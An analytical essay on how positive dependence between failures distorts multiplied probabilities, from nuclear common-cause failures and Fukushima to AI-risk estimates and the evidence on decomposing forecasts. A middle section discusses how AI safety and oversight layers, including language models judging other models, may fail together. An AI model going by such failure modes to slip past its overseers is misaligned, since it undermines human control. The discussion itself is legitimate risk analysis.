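Engineers often protect against disaster with several layers of safeguards, so that it happens only if every layer fails. If four layers each fail 10% of the time and are independent, the risk is 0.1⁴ = 0.01%. If the failures are positively dependent, this product is too low, as it would be for a chain of successes, but here the error makes the system look safer than it is.

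Analysts of nuclear risk call failures of several components from one shared cause common-cause failures. The simplest way to allow for them is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a shared cause. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page of software documentation, explains, the model assumes that every component in the group fails when that cause occurs. If each of n layers fails with probability q, then

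P(all layers fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that a shared cause makes every layer fail, and the second is the chance that the layers all fail from separate causes. When q and β are both 10%, four layers have a risk of 0.01 + 0.09⁴ = 1.0%, about 100 times what it would be if the layers were independent. The second term is so small that PTC's version leaves it out.

| Layers, each failing 10% of the time | Independent | 1% of failures share a cause | 10% of failures share a cause |
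| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.10% | 1.0% |

Extra layers soon add little protection. With β at 10%, the first layer fails 10% of the time. When all earlier layers have failed, the second fails 18% of the time, the third 59% and the fourth 94%. Going from four layers to ten leaves the risk of every layer failing at 1.0%, whereas halving β to 5% cuts it to 0.5%. Engineers can reduce β by using layers that don't share a design, a location or a maintenance routine.

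The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every layer, when it may disable only some. If a disaster requires all of them to fail, this assumption overestimates the risk. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's risk models for power plants instead use the alpha-factor model, which estimates separately how often a failure event involves one component, two, three and so on.

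The 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant shows how one cause can defeat several safeguards. The plant's structure withstood the earthquake, but the tsunami that followed bypassed several safety layers and led to core melts in three reactors, according to *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The emergency diesel generators "were drowned", and some of the batteries meant to replace them flooded too. Multiplying separate failure rates for generators and batteries would have left out the flood that disabled both. In recommendations reproduced in SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*, the IAEA keeps the principle of layered protection but calls for enough independence and diversity that no single hazard challenges every layer at once.

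### Layered estimates of AI risk

*AI Survival Stories* treats its four ways for humanity to survive AI as layers of this kind. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that the challenges to each are "structurally independent" of the challenges to the others. For example, scientific barriers would have to hold against enormous investment, while a ban would need the whole world to agree. But they acknowledge some overlap, since a strategic conflict between AI systems and people would make it harder both to give the systems safe goals and to detect and disable dangerous ones.

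Arguments from many safeguards multiply conditional probabilities, so someone who gives each safeguard a 50% chance of working must believe the last one has a 50% chance of controlling extremely powerful systems whose goals are already known to be unsafe.

Grossi objects to that last 50%. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI has safe goals. If the attempt to give AI safe goals has failed, those methods won't work. He assumes that half of the chance of successful oversight depended on them, so that chance falls from 50% to 25% and the risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. The risk rises to 10.4% if a ban, which must also have failed by then, is counted as another form of oversight.

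The numbers are inconsistent, so only the direction of this correction is reliable. Grossi assumes that safe goals guarantee successful oversight. If safe goals have a 50% chance, that kind of oversight must have at least a 50% chance, but his split gives it 25%.

He also describes how one layer could weaken another. Suppose an accident leads people to try to ban AI research, and funding dries up, but a powerful system emerges anyway by improving itself. People would then understand it less well than if research had continued, so their methods of control would be out of date. The failed ban would make the next layer less likely to work.

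The philosopher Leonard Dung makes a different criticism, that the list of survival stories may be incomplete. For example, many superhuman AI systems might keep one another in check even if none has safe goals. An estimate built from survival stories is therefore an upper bound on the risk, while one built from stories of destruction, such as Carlsmith's, is a lower bound. Dung recommends using both. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one estimate is wrong.

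Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons the friend might not come. The list could miss something, but it probably covers most of what would keep the friend at home.

Both sides assume that the probabilities for the listed layers are right. If these neglect positive dependence between the failures, the product is too low, and this error can outweigh the effect of missing survival stories. With four layers at 50% each, adding a fifth that also has a 50% chance of failure would halve the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%. But if each layer after the first should have had a 70% chance of failure given that the earlier ones failed, the risk with all five is 12%, about twice the supposed upper bound of 6.25%.

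### Whether AI safety methods share causes of failure

AI developers also increasingly rely on layered protection, because no single safety method is reliable enough. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that ten methods which each fail 10% of the time have a one in ten billion chance of all failing if their failures are independent, and a 10% chance if they always fail together. They compared seven safety methods with seven general conditions that might make them fail. For example, developers may be unwilling to accept the drawbacks of safety, such as lower performance, or AI abilities may grow suddenly or reach a level where methods that used to work no longer do.

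They tentatively conclude that the methods share many of these weaknesses, though with notable differences. The analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't supply a β for AI. It does support the rule that, when choosing research, a less reliable method can be worth more if it fails for different reasons. Suppose the existing protection fails 10% of the time. A second method that fails only 5% of the time, but always in cases where the first has failed, leaves a risk of 5%. A method that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a risk of 3%.

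*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studies a related problem in using language models to judge and supervise other models. It introduces a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap, after allowing for agreement by chance. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, a second model will become less likely to catch what the first one missed. But shared mistakes are only indirect evidence that the safeguards against a catastrophe would fail together.

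Neglecting positive dependence can therefore make a list of dangers too alarming and a set of safeguards too reassuring:

| Estimate | If independent | If all happen or fail together | Effect of neglecting positive dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of six required steps happen, 50% each | 1.6% | 50% | Too low |
| All of ten dangers are avoided, 90% each | 35% | 90% | Too low |
| All of four safeguards fail, 10% each | 0.01% | 10% | Too low |
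| At least one of ten dangers happens, 10% each | 65% | 10% | Too high |
| At least one of four safeguards works, 90% each | 99.99% | 90% | Too high |

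## Whether breaking a forecast into steps improves it

A forecast broken into steps may still be no more accurate than one made without them, even if the forecaster accounts for dependence between the steps, considers other ways the outcome could happen and avoids pulling each step's probability towards 50%. Yudkowsky rejected reasoning in stages altogether, while Kaufman thought it was probably a good method in general.

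### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

In September 2011 Kaufman was deciding whether to pay about $300 a year for cryonics. He would have paid at most $10,000 a year for certain revival, which is where his threshold of 1 in 33 comes from. People he had met through LessWrong guessed that the chance was 1 in 2, while a friend guessed less than one in a million, and none of them gave reasons. So he listed 31 things that could go wrong and gave each a probability. The LessWrong version of his post, *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?*, has these figures:

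| Part of the process | Entries | Largest entries | Chance of getting through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Getting frozen | 13 | Freezing doesn't preserve everything (50%), other (35%) | 14% |
| Staying frozen | 7 | Everyone dies (30%), his company fails (30%), other (30%) | 20% |
| Being revived | 10 | Nobody develops the technology to read the brain (50%), reading it costs too much (40%), other (40%) | 7% |
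| Anything else | 1 | Other (5%) | 95% |
| Whole chain | 31 | | 0.18%, or 1 in 567 |

Each probability assumes that nothing higher on the list has gone wrong. For example, he gave only a 5% chance that simulating him would cost too much, because he expected computers to be cheap and powerful in a world that had got that far. This rule makes some entries look wrong. In his spreadsheet *Cryonics Probabilities*, he later gave a 40% chance that all cryonics companies would fail and a 10% chance that his own would. A reader asked how one company's failure could be less likely than the failure of all of them. The 10% is the chance that his company fails, assuming that not all of them do.

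It is hard to judge whether Kaufman's estimates for later steps took enough account of earlier steps succeeding. His figures imply that someone who has been frozen and kept frozen without mishap has only a 6% chance of revival. An optimist would find 6% far too low after so much had gone well, but Kaufman could reply that no one may be able to read a frozen brain.

Kaufman conceded an error in the size of his four "other" entries, but it didn't affect his decision. Deleting all four raises the estimate to 1 in 147, still well short of his threshold of 1 in 33. He denied being a motivated sceptic. He wanted cryonics to work, and he had set the threshold before building the model. According to his first reply to Yudkowsky, two friends had mostly convinced him beforehand, and the estimate made him much more sceptical.

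### The revised model

In December 2012 Kaufman published a shorter model, with 23 named failures and one "other" category, in *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (jefftk, 2012). He had tried it on a bus with five other people, who each settled on an answer to a question before anyone shared theirs. Estimates of the chance that cryonics would work ranged from 65% down to Kaufman's own, about 1 in 1,500.

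His estimate fell even though his list was shorter, mainly because he had raised the probability that freezing fails to preserve everything from 50% to 95%. He did so after reading a neuroscientist's argument that the process irretrievably destroys information about the connections between brain cells. Had he kept 50%, the shorter model would have given about 1 in 150. A 95% chance of failure also doesn't fit well with the criticism that people choose middling probabilities.

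In the comments on *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, Yudkowsky called the list a "bias-manipulating 'unpacking' trick". He wrote that he could make success look almost certain by lumping the failures together and splitting the routes to success into ever finer categories. Someone replied that listing the paths to both failure and success would at least be better than listing neither.

As with Carlsmith's premises, people using the same list reached very different estimates. The highest of the six was about 1,000 times the lowest, or about 50 times without the entry on preservation. On the other 23 entries, the most optimistic person gave an average chance of 98% of avoiding each failure, and Kaufman gave 83%. Neither figure looks extreme, and a reader who saw only one or two entries might not notice much disagreement.

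Yudkowsky also thought the neuroscientist had misunderstood the question, because damage that nobody could repair in place might still leave enough traces to work out what the brain had been like. This disagreement about brains and future technology affects the result more than the number of steps does. But even if Kaufman had been certain that freezing preserves everything, his other entries would have given only 1 in 75.

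The spreadsheet also has other people's chains for cryonics, including one by the economist Robin Hanson. He listed ten steps, gave nine of them 80% each and the tenth 50%, and got 1 in 15. If he had used 90% instead of 80%, he would have got about 1 in 5. Probably no one can tell 80% from 90% on questions like whether future scanners will be cheap enough.

### Conversion funnels and forecasting tournaments

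Kaufman's wider defence was that businesses use the same method all the time. A conversion funnel is the series of steps that turns a website visitor into a customer, such as opening a product page, putting something in the basket and paying. Businesses estimate a rate for each step and multiply the rates together. Kaufman said, without giving figures, that the results are not perfect but are much better than guessing the overall rate directly.

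Funnels are an unusually favourable case for breaking a forecast into steps. A shop can count how many of the people who filled a basket went on to pay, so it measures that conditional probability directly instead of having to imagine what those people are like. With thousands of visitors, it also soon finds out if its estimate was wrong. Sports betting has some of the same advantages. One commenter on *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* offered it as a success for the method, since a bookmaker can break a team's chance of winning the World Cup into its chances in each game and adjust for recent results. A forecast about cryonics can't use counts of revived customers, because there are none.

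A closer parallel is the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers to forecast world events in a tournament and identified the superforecasters. In a Facebook discussion of Kaufman's post, a participant wrote that this kind of reasoning was something the top forecasters "would use all the time" and didn't recall anyone thinking it inaccurate. This is one person's memory, and the forecasters might have done as well without this reasoning. The questions also looked only a few weeks to several months ahead, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), so forecasters didn't have to imagine a world changed by several surprising events.

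The reasons researchers give for the Good Judgment Project's success don't include multiplying the probabilities of steps. In a class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock named four reasons: recruiting the right people, letting them interact, training them, and using an algorithm that pushed the combined forecasts towards 0 or 100%. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* adds that the best forecasters were more open-minded and spent more time deliberating and updating. Breaking questions into parts is one of the "commandments" that came out of the project, but the commenters on the decomposition post couldn't find a trial of them.

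### Experiments on estimating quantities

In the best-known experiments on decomposition, people estimated quantities. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon asked 151 students up to five questions, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. Half answered directly. The other half estimated the parts, such as the population, the share who smoked, and the number of cigarettes a smoker smoked per day, and the researchers calculated the answer from those estimates.

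The decomposed answers were worse in only one of 13 comparisons and significantly better in nine. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones. The gains were largest where people knew least, and there was almost no room for improvement on the number of American families, which most people could guess fairly well.

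MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that the method helps only when the answer is both very large and very uncertain. They tested 280 people on ten questions. The table gives the typical factor by which people were wrong on seven of them, so that 1 would be a perfect answer:

| Question | Direct answer | Answer built from parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
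| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 7.8 | 11 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat the world grows in a year | 46 | 6.9 |
| Car accidents in a year | 93 | 1.9 |

Decomposition improved the estimates for five of the six questions with answers in the millions or billions, but worsened them for three of the four with small answers. It did badly on the question about Argentine immigrants because people's estimates of each part varied as much as their estimates of the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that decomposition helps only when the target is hard to estimate, the parts are easier to estimate, and the errors in the parts are not all in the same direction.

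Errors in the estimates for separate steps partly cancel if they are unrelated, but not if they all run in the same direction. Suppose the correct probability for each of five steps, given the steps before it, is 80%, so the joint probability is 33%. Suppose also that a forecaster's figure for each step is typically off by five points. If her errors are unrelated, her product is typically off by about 4.6 points. If she is five points too low on every step, she gets 24%, which is about nine points too low. Someone who is too pessimistic about a project will tend to be too pessimistic about each part.

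It is uncertain how far the results on quantities carry over to probabilities. People are bad at estimating very large numbers, and MacGregor and Armstrong expected the same for very small ones, such as one in ten million. That would be a reason to multiply steps when the event is extremely rare. Most of the disputed forecasts ended at a few per cent, where people's direct judgments are less inaccurate and decomposition has less to correct.

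A third experiment was less encouraging even for quantities. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, asked people for a range of possible values, from very low to very high, for each of a set of almanac figures. Decomposition had no significant effect on accuracy or calibration, whether the researchers or the participants chose the parts. Direct answers tended to be too low and decomposed answers too high.

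### Experiments on probabilities

*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) gives Kaufman only limited support, because it tested a method that averages estimates, whereas a chain of steps multiplies them. Graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by first considering a related event. The second method was more reliable when the students repeated the test, and more accurate. To estimate the chance that a café makes a profit this way, its owner would estimate the chance if the street closes for repairs and the chance if it stays open, then weight the two by how likely the repairs are. The result always lies between her two answers. In a chain, the result is usually lower than every estimate in it, and errors that averaging would reduce can build up.

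Two theoretical papers examine how much detail is worthwhile. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived a formula for the random error in a probability assembled from parts, so that a forecaster can compare it with the error in a direct answer. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) covers forecasts that average over several possible events, like the café owner's. Earlier analyses had assumed that the number of parts doesn't affect how precisely people judge each one. The paper drops that assumption and identifies cases where splitting the question never helps, cases where it always does, and cases where it helps only near the best number of events. These differences are a reason to distrust any general rule about how finely to divide a forecast, though neither paper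 is about long chains.

Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) ran the study closest to the dispute, *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts*. They asked 36 people to forecast real events, including combinations of events. Participants estimated the probabilities of the combinations directly, and also gave the marginal and conditional probabilities from which the researchers could calculate them. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and no better at separating the events that happened from those that didn't.

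This is somewhat surprising, because people shown sets of spinners badly overestimated joint probabilities when they judged them by eye. The participants' conditional probabilities may have been poor enough to cancel the benefit of correct arithmetic. The sample was small and untrained, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove that none exists. The study is still a better guide than the experiments on tobacco and wheat, because its participants were forecasting events.

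### What a proper test would need

*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* also notes the lack of research, quoting a 2006 review that found surprisingly little in 25 years on whether decomposition improves accuracy. Most of the successes the review mentions involve time series, such as splitting a sales record into its trend and seasonal swings. According to the review, decomposition can also reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if answering so many questions tires people out.

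The post proposes an experiment in which four forecasters spend 20 minutes on each question, choosing at random whether to list steps or forecast in some other way. Together they could make 70 forecasts in under six hours. Giving both methods equal time would partly address a commenter's suspicion that decomposition helps only by making people think longer.

But 70 forecasts are probably too few. Suppose forecasters use chains for 35 questions, and the chains produce probabilities that average 10% for events that should get 20%. About seven of those events should happen, compared with the 3.5 that the forecasts imply. If 10% were right, seven or more would still happen about 6% of the time, and if 20% were right, fewer than seven would happen more than 40% of the time. The experiment could therefore easily fail to detect that a method halves every probability. With a larger experiment, researchers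 could also score the individual steps and check directly, among the chains that reach step four, whether forecasters had given the remaining steps too low a probability.

### A checking procedure

Until somebody runs such a test, a forecaster can at least find out whether her own numbers contradict each other. Consistent numbers can still be wrong, and Wright and colleagues found that coherence and calibration were less closely related than they had expected. The checks are cheap, though:

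1. Write down a direct estimate before listing any steps.
2. Leave out or merge the steps that nobody doubts.
3. Before judging each step, describe in a sentence or two what the world looks like if the earlier ones have happened.
4. Multiply the last few steps alone, and ask whether that is a believable forecast for someone who has watched the earlier ones succeed.
5. Estimate the opposite outcome as a separate question, listing what would have caused it.
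6. Compare the result with the direct estimate.

Suppose a local reporter wants to know whether trains will stop at her town's disused station within six years. She has just come from an enthusiastic public meeting, and her direct estimate is 35%. She then lists eight steps:

| Step | First figure | After checks 2 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Council pays for a study | 90% | left out |
| Study finds enough passengers | 60% | 60% |
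| Rail company agrees to stop there | 60% | 80% |
| Government pays for the work | 50% | 65% |
| Owner sells the land | 80% | 90% |
| Council grants planning permission | 80% | 95% |
| Builders finish within six years | 60% | 60% |
| Inspectors approve the station | 90% | left out |
| Product | 5.6% | 16% |

The council has already approved the money for the study, and inspectors rarely reject a finished station, so she leaves those steps out. She then imagines that the study comes out well. The rail company was mainly worried about passenger numbers, so it becomes more likely to agree. Government funding also becomes more likely, because the government would have both a good study and a willing company to consider. A good study wouldn't make the builders faster, so she leaves that step at 60%.

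For the fourth check, she multiplies the last three steps and gets 51%, her forecast for a town that already has its study, its rail company and its money. She looks up other stations that got this far and finds that eight of twelve opened within the time she is allowing. Twelve is a small sample, so she uses 65% instead of 67%, which brings her overall forecast to 20%. She had reached 51% by thinking of building projects that miss tight deadlines, but she is allowing six years, which is not a tight deadline.

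Next she asks how likely the station is to still be closed in six years, and answers 75%. While listing the causes, she remembers that the town elects a new council next year, which might drop the plan. She had left out this step, and she gives the plan a 90% chance of surviving the election. She also notices that if the government refused to pay, a developer who wants to build houses nearby might pay instead. She gives this a 20% chance, which adds about two points. The two changes almost cancel, so the total is still 20%.

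Her 20% for an open station and 75% for a closed one add up to 95%, which is close enough to 100%. Her direct estimate of 35% and the 75% add up to 110%, so at least one of them has to change. She gives a good study a 60% chance, and the station can't open without one, so 35% would mean that a good study leads to an open station 58% of the time. She can name several towns where a good study didn't lead to a station, so she thinks 58% is too high. She settles on 20% to 25%, about four times her first product and well below her first guess.

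She has to be able to give a reason for each change. If she had adjusted the probabilities just to make them multiply to 35%, the estimates would still have agreed, but she would have learned nothing about the station.
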